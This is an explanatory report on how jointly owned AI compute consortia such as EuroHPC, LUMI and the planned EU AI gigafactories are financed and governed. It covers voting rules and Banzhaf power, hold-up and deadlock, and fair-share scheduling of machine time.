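# How jointly owned AI compute consortia fail: voting, leadership change and exit

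## What a jointly owned AI compute consortium is and why members distrust each other

An AI compute consortium is a group of two or more parties, usually governments, universities or companies, that jointly own or control a facility for training and running AI models. "Compute" means the processors and time on them. The parties collaborate because most of them cannot afford a large machine alone. Each still has its own voters, shareholders or funders, and its own view of who should use the machine and on what terms.

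A facility of this kind has a site, a power supply, chips, an operator, a board and users, and different parties often control each of these. The site is the land, the building and the cooling. The power supply must be large, since the biggest AI data centres can now draw more than a gigawatt, above the average demand of the city of San Diego. The chips are specialised processors, mostly GPUs, and account for most of the cost. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, estimates that a typical site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The operator runs the machine day to day and holds its administrator access. The board represents the owners. The users receive access time, a share of the machine's computing time.

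The LUMI supercomputer is in Kajaani, Finland, in a data centre of the Finnish computing centre CSC. An EU body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, owns the machine, and a consortium of eleven countries from Iceland to Poland hosts it. According to LUMI's *Resource allocation* page, half of the resources belong to the EU body, which distributes them by peer review, and the eleven countries share the rest according to what each paid. A Danish researcher can therefore run a job on Denmark's share of an EU-owned machine under Finnish management.

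Renting looks similar to the user, but a tenant has a contract and no vote. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, is a clear example of renting. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* entry lists SpaceXAI as owner of the chips and Anthropic, which signed for the whole capacity in May 2026, as the user. The price is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or roughly $45 billion, as Bavto (2026) reports on the data-centre site Baxtel. Epoch AI estimates that the site cost $12.9 billion to build. Electricity and staff must explain some of the gap and scarcity much of the rest, but the difference shows why a party that needs compute for many years might prefer to own it.

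A national programme also differs from a jointly owned consortium because it answers to a single government. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) groups the US National AI Research Resource with EuroHPC because both pool publicly funded compute for broad access. Control of the two is very different, though, because EuroHPC has to satisfy several dozen governments at once and the American programme only one.

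Some arrangements are borderline cases of joint ownership. The EU plans to build very large sites called AI gigafactories, and its rules let public bodies either own part of the machine or buy access time in advance. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the July 2026 call for bids used the second option. The private partners will own each facility together, and the governments will be something like anchor tenants with a veto over a change of ownership.

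### Four legal forms

Joint owners can bind themselves in several ways. The most formal is a treaty organisation, which states create by signing a convention and which has a legal existence separate from theirs. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the standard example. No AI computing facility has this form, but *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) offers CERN as a precedent for one. This Oxford-led memo proposes a shared AI programme among countries other than the United States and China.

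A joint undertaking is a body that the EU creates by regulation, without a new treaty, and that participating states and private members join. The relevant example is EuroHPC, founded in 2018. Under its 2021 regulation, EuroHPC owns the most powerful machines outright and co-owns the mid-range ones with the states that host them. Before it buys a machine, it must conclude a hosting agreement, which sets the duties of whoever houses and runs the machine. The EU's court has jurisdiction over disputes under that agreement.

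Companies more often set up a jointly owned company, which holds the assets while each party holds shares in it. Quartz (2026) describes Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, as a joint venture with Oracle and the investment group SoftBank. However, Epoch AI lists Oracle as the only owner of Stargate's best-known site, in Abilene, Texas, so a programme described as a joint venture can include a site that one company owns alone.

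In its lightest form, a consortium is only a contract. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) defines a gigafactory consortium as either a new legal entity or an association of existing ones "bound by a consortium agreement", set up for at least five years. The second type owns nothing in its own name, so it depends on how the agreement is drafted. It acts through a coordinator, a single legal entity authorized to sign for the other members. If the site spans several countries, the agreement must specify which host is liable for what.

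### Why parties pool

The economic argument for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people use it, while the cost of running it grows with use. Ten countries that train one model together therefore each pay about a tenth of what they would pay to train it alone, and none of them gets a worse model. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a companion essay to the Oxford-led memo on the OECD's AI site, compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies.

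Advocates sometimes apply the analogy too broadly. It is a reason to share training, but a much weaker reason to share the machines that later answer users' questions, because each country needs those in proportion to its own demand. The EU's definition of a gigafactory covers both training and answering questions.

Abecassis and colleagues estimated the fixed cost by starting from the $3 billion of hardware in the cluster that trained xAI's Grok-3 and multiplying by 1.9 a year, the growth rate of leading clusters between 2019 and 2025. Their estimates leave out buildings. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* entry, on a site in Indiana where Anthropic uses chips that Amazon owns, gives a 2026 figure to check them against. That figure includes buildings, so the last column below subtracts about a third, the typical share of non-hardware costs.

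| Date | Leading cluster, hardware only (Abecassis and colleagues) | New Carlisle, whole site (Epoch AI) | New Carlisle, hardware only (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.0bn | $23.7bn (December) | $16bn |
| 2026 | $5.7bn | $39.3bn (October) | $27bn |
| 2027 | $10.8bn | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2028 | $20.6bn | $72.9bn (projected, first quarter) | $50bn |

On this comparison, the memo's 2026 figure is too low by a factor of almost five, and the hardware at New Carlisle already costs more than the memo projected for 2028. The two columns do not measure quite the same thing, because a whole data centre need not serve one training run, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. If the biggest single cluster at New Carlisle took up only a fifth of the site, the memo's figure would be about right. The power estimates behind Epoch AI's figures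 can also be off by a factor of 1.4 or more, but that is not enough to close the gap.

A single training run is only part of what an AI developer spends on compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of released models and the rest to experiments and other research. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though that figure includes the cost of serving customers.

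Higher costs make it harder for any mid-sized country to go alone, which is the case for pooling, but they also make it doubtful that the pool is big enough. Abecassis and colleagues count on more than €20 billion of EU commitments across all sites, and New Carlisle alone has cost about twice that. Their best reply is that a developer who learns from the leaders which experiments worked can skip most of the ones that failed, so a pool that stays somewhat behind the frontier needs much less money than the leaders spend.

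The case for joint ownership is easier to make for smaller ambitions. Norway is putting €20.4 million into LUMI-AI, a new machine planned for Kajaani. Sigma2, the body through which Norway takes part, says in *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026) that the Norwegian share alone will provide more computing power than Olivia, the most powerful supercomputer in Norway.

### Why distrust matters once the money is spent

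In a simple example, two countries each pay €500 million for a facility on the territory of one of them (the host). Each is entitled to half of the machine's time, which is worth €600 million to it over the machine's life. Both expect to gain €100 million, so both sign the agreement.

Their contract fixes the shares and the initial electricity price but doesn't cover what happens if the host's parliament puts a levy on data-centre power. Economists call this an incomplete contract, and every long-term agreement is incomplete to some degree. Nobody can foresee every case, and some foreseeable ones are hard to prove to a judge, such as the operator deliberately scheduling a maintenance shutdown during the partner's biggest job.

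Soon after the machine starts, the levy arrives and the host asks its partner for more money. Suppose a buyer would give €200 million for the partner's half, which is worth €600 million to the partner if it stays. The partner will then pay up to €400 million rather than sell, though any payment above €100 million leaves it worse off than if it had never joined. Demanding better terms from a partner that has already made an investment it cannot move is called hold-up. The host's grievance over the levy may be honest or invented, and the partner may be unable to tell which.

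A partner that expects the host to reopen the terms stays out, and a project that would have benefited both countries never starts. The host therefore has good reason to promise in advance that it will not reopen them. The ministers who make this promise may mean it, but once the chips are installed, they or their successors would gain by breaking it, and the partner knows that. Economists call this a commitment problem. Fixing it generally means giving the partner something it can withhold in return, such as a second site on its own soil or half of the administrator keys.

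The host can also be at risk. It has built a hall and a grid connection large enough for two members, so if its partner stops paying its share of the running costs, the host is left with a half-used building. The EU's 2021 regulation addresses a similar problem by letting the Commission cut, suspend or end the EU's contribution if the other members fail to pay theirs.

How exposed a partner is to the host depends on what it paid for. In Epoch AI's typical cost split, about a third goes to land, construction and electrical plant, which a departing partner can't take with it. It could in principle remove its chips, but only if the host lets them leave the site. Chips also lose value every year, so the host can gain bargaining power just by delaying, because the partner would recover less by leaving.

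In the theory that the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed from the 1980s, ownership matters because it gives the owner of an asset the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Joint owners share this right, which a tenant gives up. Sharing it protects each owner from the others but also lets each obstruct them.

Careful drafting reduces the gaps in these agreements but does not close them all. The Council of the European Union lists thirteen matters that a gigafactory hosting agreement must settle, including liability, quality of service, transfer of ownership and jurisdiction for disputes. The 2021 regulation has a similar list of twelve for EuroHPC's supercomputers. Neither list covers a member's withdrawal from the consortium, though the parties are free to add terms for it.

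### What exists in late 2026

The facilities that parties already share, or have ordered, are mostly European and mostly public:

- **EuroHPC's supercomputers.** By January 2026 the joint undertaking had procured twelve, as EuroHPC JU (2026) reported, including JUPITER in Germany, which runs about 24,000 GPUs, and Alice Recoque in France. It was also overseeing nineteen "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres with support for AI developers, and thirteen smaller "antennas" attached to them.
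- **LUMI and LUMI-AI.** LUMI is running, with its eleven host countries. EuroHPC has signed the contract with the supplier Bull for LUMI-AI, which has six partner countries.
- **Stargate.** The programme is a joint venture, with the reservation about who owns the Abilene site.

The Trillion Parameter Consortium, which often appears in such lists, is a research collaboration whose member centres keep their own machines.

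Two larger schemes are still only plans. In *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, Stan (2026) reported in July that the EU had opened bidding with only about €1 billion committed. The partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose has no members yet.

The leading companies work on a larger scale. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, has computing power equivalent to nearly 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI names a single owner for each of the five largest data centres it tracks. No jointly owned facility of that size has run long enough to show how it fails. Much of the evidence on disputes between joint owners therefore comes from smaller shared supercomputers, CERN and other international organisations, older research consortia, and companies that have gone to court over a shared data centre.

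## Who decides: shares, votes and deadlock

Joint owners share the right to decide whatever their contract leaves open, so they need a rule to settle disagreements. The rule sets how the members divide the votes and the voting threshold, the share of votes a decision needs to pass. Members tend to negotiate harder over the division, because ministers have to defend it at home. But a difference of a few votes around the threshold can matter more, and at EuroHPC it can leave a government that paid tens of millions of euros with no influence.

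### One member, one vote

Each member state has one vote on CERN's Council. Under the laboratory's 1953 convention, each state may send two delegates, by custom an official and a scientist, who share that vote. Most decisions need a simple majority of the states present and voting, while the budget needs two thirds of them. Appointing a Director-General needs two thirds of all member states, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

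A CERN member state's contribution does not affect how many votes it has. Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Italy together pay well over half of the budget but hold four of the 25 votes. The thirteen smallest contributors pay less than a fifth of the budget and could in theory outvote everyone else.

In practice, a majority of CERN's member states has to persuade the minority rather than outvote it, whatever the convention allows, because it needs the minority's money for the next twenty years. By June 1994, seventeen of the nineteen members were ready to approve the Large Hadron Collider, now CERN's main accelerator. Germany and the United Kingdom held out because they thought that France and Switzerland, the host states, gained more from the laboratory than they paid for. The Council waited until the hosts had agreed to contribute extra, and approved the machine in December.

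Equal votes also suit CERN because its members don't compete for shares of the machine. Committees choose experiments on scientific merit, and physicists from many countries work on the same data. Members of a compute consortium do compete, because a machine-day (the use of the whole machine for one day) given to a Finnish language model is unavailable to a Polish one. If thirteen small members could vote themselves more machine-days, the large ones would insist on fixing everyone's share in the contract, weighting votes by what each member pays, or both.

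### Votes weighted by use

Governments set up Intelsat, an international consortium, in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Each member's votes depended on its investment, which in turn depended on its expected share of long-distance traffic. The American company Comsat began with 61%, the western European members together had 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan had the remaining 8.5%. New members could dilute these shares by at most 17%, so Comsat could not fall below 50.6%.

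Comsat could therefore block anything. To keep it from also deciding everything, the founding agreement required important decisions to have at least 12.5 points of support beyond Comsat's own votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together held only 8.5, so Comsat needed some of the Europeans. But if the governing committee failed to settle a budget, a major contract or the type of satellite system within sixty days, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points, and Comsat could proceed without Europe if all three of those countries sided with it.

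Comsat was also the system's manager, which made the arrangement harder for the others to accept, and they used the negotiations over a permanent agreement to change it. From 1973 no member of the new board could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much it had invested. An important decision could pass with the support of either at least four members holding two thirds of the votes, or all but three members, whatever their votes. With 40%, Comsat could block a two-thirds majority by itself, but it needed three allies to block a decision under the second rule.

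Intelsat also recalculated shares as traffic changed, and Comsat's had fallen to roughly a quarter by the 1980s. This is the best argument for tying votes to use, because power shifted without anyone having to reopen the treaty. A compute consortium that copied this system would have to guard against members inflating their use, since idle processors are easy to fill with worthless jobs. Intelsat discouraged this by requiring members that used more to invest more.

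### EuroHPC's mixed system

EuroHPC's governing board has one representative from the European Commission, acting for the Union, and one from each participating state. Under the statutes that the European Union adopted in 2021, the board must first try to reach consensus, and it votes if that fails. The Union always holds 50% of the votes as a single block, and the states divide the other 50% equally on some questions and by weight on others. The Council of the European Union added rules for AI gigafactories in January 2026.

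| Question | How the states divide their half | What a decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| General administration: the administrative budget, the executive director, ending a defaulter's membership, conditions for the Union's time on supercomputers | Equally | The Union and at least half of the states' votes |
| Plans for buying supercomputers and the choice of hosts; selection of gigafactory consortia and conditions for the Union's time on gigafactories | Only EU member states vote | The Union and 55% of those states, with 65% of their population |
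| Tenders for a particular supercomputer, and its transfer, sale or decommissioning; decisions related to a gigafactory's public governance body | In proportion to contributions to that facility | 75% of all votes |
| Research, skills and networking programmes | Equally at a first vote, then as in the second row | The Union and 55% of the states' votes, then the second row's majority |

The Union has a veto everywhere, since the states' votes never add up to more than 50%. It keeps its half of the votes however much it pays. If the states put twice as much as the Union into a gigafactory, they would still share only half of the votes.

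Members outside the EU can vote on some questions but not others. Norway, which is helping to fund LUMI-AI, can vote on that machine's tenders and eventual sale in proportion to its contribution, but it cannot vote on which country hosts a machine. Its vote counts as much as Germany's on the conditions for using the Union's share of a supercomputer. For gigafactories, only EU states now vote on those conditions.

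EuroHPC's population rule for choosing hosts comes from the procedures of the Council of the European Union. In the Council, a blocking minority (a group of members large enough to stop a decision) must include at least four states. EuroHPC's statutes have no such condition, so Germany, France and a third country of about Belgium's size could together block a choice of host on population alone.

On most questions, absent members count in the total, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. EuroHPC had 38 participating states in June 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a set of preliminary slides for bidders. A general administrative decision therefore needs the Union and half the states, which is nineteen. If ten states miss the meeting, it needs nineteen of the 28 present, or more than two thirds. The Council of the EU's *Annex to the Proposal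 for a Council Regulation* (2021), a negotiating draft, seems to show the presidency cutting this threshold from 75% of the states' votes to 50%. With today's membership, ten states could block the administrative budget under the 75% threshold, while blocking it under the final rule takes twenty.

### How much a vote is worth

A member can hold many votes and still have no power to change a result. The Banzhaf index measures that power. It is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who showed in 1965 that some members of a county board in New York had votes that could never affect the outcome.

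The normalized Banzhaf index measures voting power by considering every possible group of members. A group wins if its votes reach the threshold, and a member is decisive in a winning group if the group would lose without it. A member's index is the number of groups in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members. In 1958 the six states of the European Economic Community had 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1 votes, with 12 needed to pass the Commission's proposals. Any group of the other five states had an even total, so Luxembourg's single vote could never raise a group's total from 11 to 12, and its index was zero.

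Suppose that three states help buy a EuroHPC supercomputer and that their contributions give them 24, 14 and 12 votes. The Union has 50 and the threshold is 75, so the Union needs the support of at least two states. There are four winning groups: the Union with each of the three pairs of states, and all four members together. The Union is needed in all four. Each state is needed only in the two groups that contain it and one other state, because the full group would still win without any one state. The counts are 4, 2, 2 and 2, so the Union has 40% of the power and each state has 20%. The state with 24 votes has no more power than the one with 12.

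If the largest state pays slightly more, so that the votes are 50, 26, 13 and 11, the Union and that state have 76 votes together and can decide alone. The Union and the two smaller states have only 74. There are again four winning groups, but the Union and the largest state are decisive in all of them and the other two states in none. The Union and the largest state therefore each have 50% of the power, and the other two have 0%, although they paid 24 of every 50 euros that came from the states.

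| Votes of the Union and the states | Smallest winning groups at a threshold of 75 | Banzhaf power |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | Both | 50%, 50% |
| 50, 25, 25 | The Union and either state | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| 50, 30, 20 | The Union and the larger state | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 50, 24, 14, 12 | The Union and any two states | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% |
| 50, 26, 13, 11 | The Union and the largest state | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% |

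If one state has paid more than half of the states' money, the other states have no power under this rule, however many of them there are.

This could easily happen at a gigafactory. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) allow several states to jointly match the Union's funding, and give the example of one state paying €120 million and another €80 million. Their votes would be 30 and 20, as in the third row, so the second state would pay €80 million but its vote would never be decisive. If both paid €100 million, the Union could pass a decision with either of them, and neither could block one alone.

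Votes follow *committed* contributions, so control can also change later. Under the same specifications, the Union may contribute up to €800 million more to expand a large gigafactory, and the states must at least match its contribution. If the state that began with €80 million committed €500 million of the match and its partner committed €300 million, their totals would be €580 million and €420 million. Their votes would become 29 and 21, and the partner would lose the control it had shared with the Union.

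The index treats every grouping as equally likely, although governments have regular allies, and it does not account for the board's duty to seek consensus. A state with no voting power still keeps its access time, which is based on its contribution and which the majority cannot vote away. But the questions in the 75% row include selling the machine, so a state with no power there could not stop the others from selling a machine it had helped to buy.

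The statutes suspend the votes of a member that does not pay, but neither that rule nor the 75% rule settles whether the suspended votes still count toward the total. Take the consortium in which the Union has 50 votes and the three states have 24, 14 and 12, and suppose that the largest state stops paying. If its 24 votes stay in the total, the remaining members have 76 votes and need 75, so each of them has a veto. If the 24 votes are removed from the total, the threshold falls to 57 and the Union can decide with either remaining state.

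### Domination and paralysis

A voting rule can fail by letting one member or a fixed alliance decide everything, or by letting too many members block decisions. Reducing one danger usually increases the other.

In the example with votes of 50, 26, 13 and 11, raising EuroHPC's threshold from 75% to 80% would increase the two smaller states' power from zero to 12.5% each, because the Union and the largest state could no longer pass a decision without one of them. Of the sixteen possible groups, however, only three could pass a decision, down from four. In the consortium with votes of 50, 24, 14 and 12, the same change would reduce the two smaller states' power from 20% to 12.5% each, because the state with 24 votes would gain a veto.

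The sociologist James Coleman proposed measuring a body's ability to act by the share of possible groupings of its members that can win a vote. For these four members, seven of the sixteen groupings can win under a simple majority, four at a 75% threshold, three at 80% and one under unanimity. A simple majority makes action easiest, but it gives the Union 70% of the power in both examples.

Deadlock is more expensive for a compute consortium than for most joint owners, because its main asset loses value quickly. Under EuroHPC JU's specifications, a gigafactory costs €4–5 billion or more. If about €3 billion of that is hardware with a useful life of five years, the hardware loses around €50 million in value every month. A laboratory can spend half a year persuading two reluctant governments, as CERN did in 1994, and lose little, but at that rate a consortium with its chips already installed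 would lose about €300 million.

A decision can also be delayed when every government is in favour, because one that depends on money from many parliaments has to wait for the slowest. In answers to governments published before the gigafactory call, EuroHPC JU said it planned the call for February 2026 or later. It came out at the end of July, with bids due by 12 November, according to Open Future. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now gives deadlines of 3 December for the large sites and 4 February 2027 for the medium-sized ones. EuroHPC gave the medium-sized group extra time so that all member states could finish their budget procedures. Bidders who had already started or submitted a tender had to do it again through new links.

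When every member has a veto, one member can block a decision indefinitely. The World Trade Organization appoints its appeal judges by consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments until the appeal body could no longer hear cases, in December 2019. The other members could do nothing under the rules, and several dozen of them eventually set up a separate appeal system. The owners of a shared machine would find this much harder, because they would have to build a second machine without the objector.

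### Remedies and what they cost

A **reserved matter** is a decision that managers cannot take without the owners' prior approval. Shareholders' agreements usually list things like new debt, the sale of major assets and the admission of new owners. The approval requirement can protect a small member regardless of its share. If selling the machine required the consent of every contributing state, the two states with 13 and 11 votes could each block a sale, the outcome they have most reason to fear.

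Consent rights also let members trade their consent for concessions. A member that doesn't mind the sale can still use its vote to hold up the others until it gets cheaper electricity or more machine-days. The longer the list of consent rights, the closer the consortium gets to unanimity. A good list is short and covers decisions that are rare and hard to reverse. Annual budgets are a poor fit unless the agreement extends last year's budget when the members can't agree. Even then, the member happiest with last year's budget has a stronger bargaining position.

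Reserved matters cause a further problem for gigafactories. A gigafactory's coordinator must be under effective EU control, and EuroHPC JU's specifications define control broadly, as decisive influence in any form, including "veto rights of any kind". An American investor that asked for the usual minority protections could therefore put a bid at risk if its vetoes gave it decisive influence over the coordinator. The consortium can reduce this risk by naming a European shareholder as coordinator instead of the joint company. The investor would then have vetoes in the joint company but none over the coordinator, and that may not be what it wanted.

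**Outside arbitration.** Members can agree in advance to let an outsider settle disputes they can't resolve themselves. This works when evidence can settle the dispute, such as whether the operator delivered the promised uptime or counted machine-days correctly. It works badly for questions of strategy. An arbitrator knows no better than the members whether to buy next year's chips now or wait, and may split the difference, which rewards whoever made the more extreme demand. Final-offer arbitration, best known from baseball salary disputes, removes that reward by requiring the arbitrator to pick one side's figure unchanged, but it suits little besides disputes over price.

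The EU's court hears disputes under the hosting agreement for gigafactories, as it does for supercomputers. EU law calls this provision an arbitration clause, although it sends disputes to a court. According to EuroHPC JU's slides, cases would go to the General Court, with an appeal to the Court of Justice. The judges' independence is not in serious doubt, but a company from outside the EU might still prefer a tribunal outside every party's own legal system. The bigger worry is that cases at the General Court usually take well over a year, while the hardware has a useful life of five years.

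The simplest way to break a tie is to give the chair a casting vote. In a consortium of two equal members, however, this gives full control to whichever member appoints the chair, so the members compete over that appointment instead. Rotating the chair every year shares the advantage but encourages each side to postpone decisions until its own turn. A casting vote makes most sense for questions where any answer is better than none, such as the date of a maintenance shutdown. EuroHPC's board elects its chair for two years and may extend the term once, but the statutes give the chair no casting vote. One would rarely help anyway, because no decision passes without the Union's support.

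Intelsat's members required a high majority for the first sixty days, which gave the minority time to bargain, and a lower one after that, which weakened the minority's position. A compute consortium could use a similar falling threshold, but it would need a shorter waiting period and should not apply the lower threshold to irreversible decisions.

### The public governance body of an AI gigafactory

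Governments that only buy access time, as under the current call, have no shareholder's vote. What they have is a public governance body, which the Council of the European Union made compulsory for each gigafactory in the 2026 regulation. It consists of representatives of the Commission and of the states that fund that site. The consortium keeps its "management and operational autonomy", but it must obtain the body's explicit approval before:

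- making an access agreement with an entity from a non-EU country that might raise concerns about the Union's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security;
- substantially changing the gigafactory's legal and financial structure or its control in a way that affects the Union or the funding states, for example through a new ultimate owner, a major financial restructuring or the removal of critical assets from the EU;
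- significantly changing the gigafactory's strategic purpose.

This list of reserved matters is short, and two of the three are rare, hard-to-reverse decisions, which are well suited to being reserved. They also address the risk that a different company will be running the site five years after the contract is signed, which should worry any public customer of a private data centre. EuroHPC JU's slides also list powers to monitor the project's finances and to ask about planned changes of ownership. Early information matters because a veto over a sale is much less useful once the buyer has signed and the seller has run out of cash.

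The access rule is weaker than it looks because the consortium earns money from the contracts it assesses. Through its own screening of users, it is the first to judge whether a contract "might raise concerns". The body also monitors who uses the facility and can suggest further checks. Open Future points out that global technology companies may become large anchor customers and keep operational autonomy over their part of the capacity, though EuroHPC JU's specifications require end users of that part to be screened too. Still, a contract giving half of the machine to one American cloud company could pass if nobody considered it a security concern, although it would affect European users far more than many of the contracts that would fail.

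The private partners control much else, including prices for commercial customers and the day-to-day schedule. When a government wants the whole machine for a large training run, the consortium must make its best efforts to accommodate it by mutual agreement, but the governments cannot force the decision by vote.

How the body votes could matter as much as its list of powers. The regulation leaves the body's working arrangements to the hosting agreement. The slides provide for one representative from the Commission and one from each national contracting authority, but give no voting formula. EuroHPC's own board makes its decisions about the body under the 75% rule, with votes weighted by contribution. In the gigafactory that two states fund with €120 million and €80 million, the two states can together overrule the Commission if each of the three representatives has one vote and a majority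 is enough. If votes are weighted by contribution, the Commission and the larger state can approve a change of owner against the smaller state's objection, even if that state hosts one of the sites. A finance ministry would do well to check which formula its contract contains before committing money.

The regulation also sets no deadline for the body's answer and no default if it doesn't answer. A consortium in financial trouble may have a week to accept new investors. If it needs approval first, a rescue could fail while representatives wait for instructions from their capitals, even if none of them opposes it. The hosting agreement could set a time limit after which silence counts as consent, at least for restructurings that leave control in the EU. Governments would then have to accept that they might lose their veto by missing an email.

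The governance body matters more because governments have little say earlier on. In its answers before the call, EuroHPC JU ruled out any role for member states in evaluating and selecting consortia, so that the choice would not be attributable to an individual state, which matters under EU state aid rules. In its view, even a government that limited its commitment to a gigafactory in a single country would have too much control over which consortium it financed. The same governments sit on EuroHPC's governing board, which adopts the final ranking, but the board bases that ranking on the experts' evaluation. A government may therefore be committed for five years or more to partners it was not allowed to choose, with the governance body as its main means of stopping them from selling the site to someone else.

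## Paying for the machine and dividing its time

Consortium members buy a share of the machine, then convert that share into computing time. A government can lose out at either step. Its €100 million may buy a smaller share than its ministers expected, or the government may hold the agreed share but not get computing time in the months when it needs it.

### What the gigafactory money buys

Under a regulation that the Council of the European Union adopted in January 2026, the Union pays up to 17% of the investment in a gigafactory's computing infrastructure, and one or more participating states must at least match that. The 17% applies to chips, storage, networking, racks, cooling and system software, but not to the land, the hall or general utilities. The consortium pays for everything else, including all the running costs. The Union and each state must receive access time in direct proportion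 to what they contributed, whether the Union owns part of the machine or buys time in advance.

In the July 2026 call, which offers only the purchase of time, EuroHPC JU's specifications divide the sites into two lots:

| | Medium-sized sites (Lot 1) | Large sites (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of consortia | 4 | 3 |
| First phase: minimum size, in Nvidia H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| First phase: Union money per consortium | €100 million | €200 million |
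| Second phase: minimum size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Second phase: extra Union money per consortium | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids, as of early December 2026 | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

The Union's funding totals €5 billion, and the member states' is at least as much. According to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026), the Commission hopes to attract at least €20 billion in private investment as well.

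On 22 October, three weeks before the original deadline, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had received no bids and had moved the deadline to 3 December. This is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies rarely submit a bid worth billions early. The later extensions are a little more worrying. Bidders for the medium-sized sites got extra time, and then bidders for the large sites were given until 30 December, as El Derecho reported at the end of November. One bidder for a large site is a Spanish group that includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander and Telefónica.

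At the start of December, EuroHPC had not selected any consortium. The Commission still plans to choose the winners in early 2027. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the sites should begin operating within 18 months of selection, which would be the second half of 2028 at the latest. A consortium may commit to an earlier date in its bid.

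Only the first phase has firm funding. EuroHPC JU's preliminary briefing in June and the final specifications both left the second-phase money to the next EU budget. Of the Union's €5 billion, €1 billion comes from the current budget, which ends in 2027. The other €4 billion depends on a budget that the EU has not yet adopted and on a successor to EuroHPC itself. Bidders must still submit a binding roadmap for reaching full size. They don't have to expand until the money arrives, but then they have only twelve months. To meet that deadline, a consortium has to secure land and a grid connection for the larger site years before it knows whether its main public customer will pay.

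The 17% limit can also reduce the amounts in the table. A large site needs about €1.18 billion of computing equipment for 17% of the cost to reach the Union's full €200 million. EuroHPC JU expects the first phase of such a site to draw 20 to 50 megawatts, which means $0.6–1.5 billion of equipment at Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt. A consortium at the bottom of this range would get only about half of the €200 million, and the states' contribution would probably shrink with it.

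The share of the machine's time that public money buys depends on the price. A site with 40,000 chips supplies about 1.75 billion chip-hours in five years. If the Union and a state each spend €200 million at €2 per chip-hour, together they get 200 million chip-hours, or 11% of the total. If they had instead paid 34% of the computing investment as co-owners, they would get 34% of the time. To buy that much time with the same €400 million, they would need a price of about €0.67 per chip-hour.

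The comparison is a bit unfair to the purchase model. A co-owner pays at the start and shares the loss if the project fails, while the buyers pay nothing until the machine passes a technical audit, and then pay in instalments over five years. The price also includes managed services. At a large site, the first contract allocates 60% of the public time to a platform for developing and training models and 40% to ready-made AI services, mainly for public administrations and small companies. In the €2 example, the platform's share equals about 2,700 of the site's 40,000 chips running all year.

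A government's pledge binds it only if EuroHPC selects a site on its territory, according to answers that EuroHPC JU published before the call. Otherwise the pledge lapses, though the government may still buy time elsewhere. Pledges could be provisional at first but had to become firm six weeks before the deadline. El Derecho reports that 18 member states are part of the joint purchase. France plans to contribute €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. That would equal the Union's first-phase money for one medium-sized site, or half of it for a large one. A country that pledges nothing gets no site and no time of its own. Its universities can still apply for the Union's time, which is open to users from every member state, and a small country may do better this way than by pledging.

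### Fair-share scheduling

Once the members have their shares, somebody has to decide whose job runs next. On a supercomputer a scheduler does this, a program that keeps a queue of jobs and starts them as processors become free. Slurm is a widely used one, and LUMI runs it. Slurm's documentation gives this formula for its classic fair-share method:

F = 2^(−U/S)

S is the member's share of the machine and U is its share of recent use. The score F lies between 0 and 1. A member that has used nothing scores 1, and one that has used exactly its share scores 0.5. For a consortium of three members, the scores might look like this:

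| Member | Share (S) | Recent use (U) | Score (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | 0.35 |
| B | 40% | 35% | 0.55 |
| C | 20% | 5% | 0.84 |

If nothing else differs, C's next job starts before B's and B's before A's. If B and C have no jobs waiting, A can fill the whole machine without making them worse off, which is the main advantage of the method. It also gives members no reason to run worthless jobs, because doing so lowers their own score.

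The score is only one part of a job's priority. Slurm multiplies it by a weight that the site's managers choose, then adds other terms, such as the job's size and how long it has waited. A site that weights waiting time heavily favours members who submit many jobs early, whatever their score. An agreement that promises only "access in proportion to shares" therefore lets whoever sets the weights decide much of the order in which jobs run. Slurm also has more than one way to calculate the score. Its current default, Fair Tree, ranks members by share divided by use, so every user from a member that has used less relative to its share scores higher than any user from a member that has used more.

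By default, Slurm halves the weight of past use every week, so work from four weeks ago counts a sixteenth as much as work done now. A member with a 25% share that stays away for half a year comes back with a score close to 1, but it doesn't get back the 46 machine-days it missed. If the site chooses a longer half-life, a member that has run one large job stays at the back of the queue for months.

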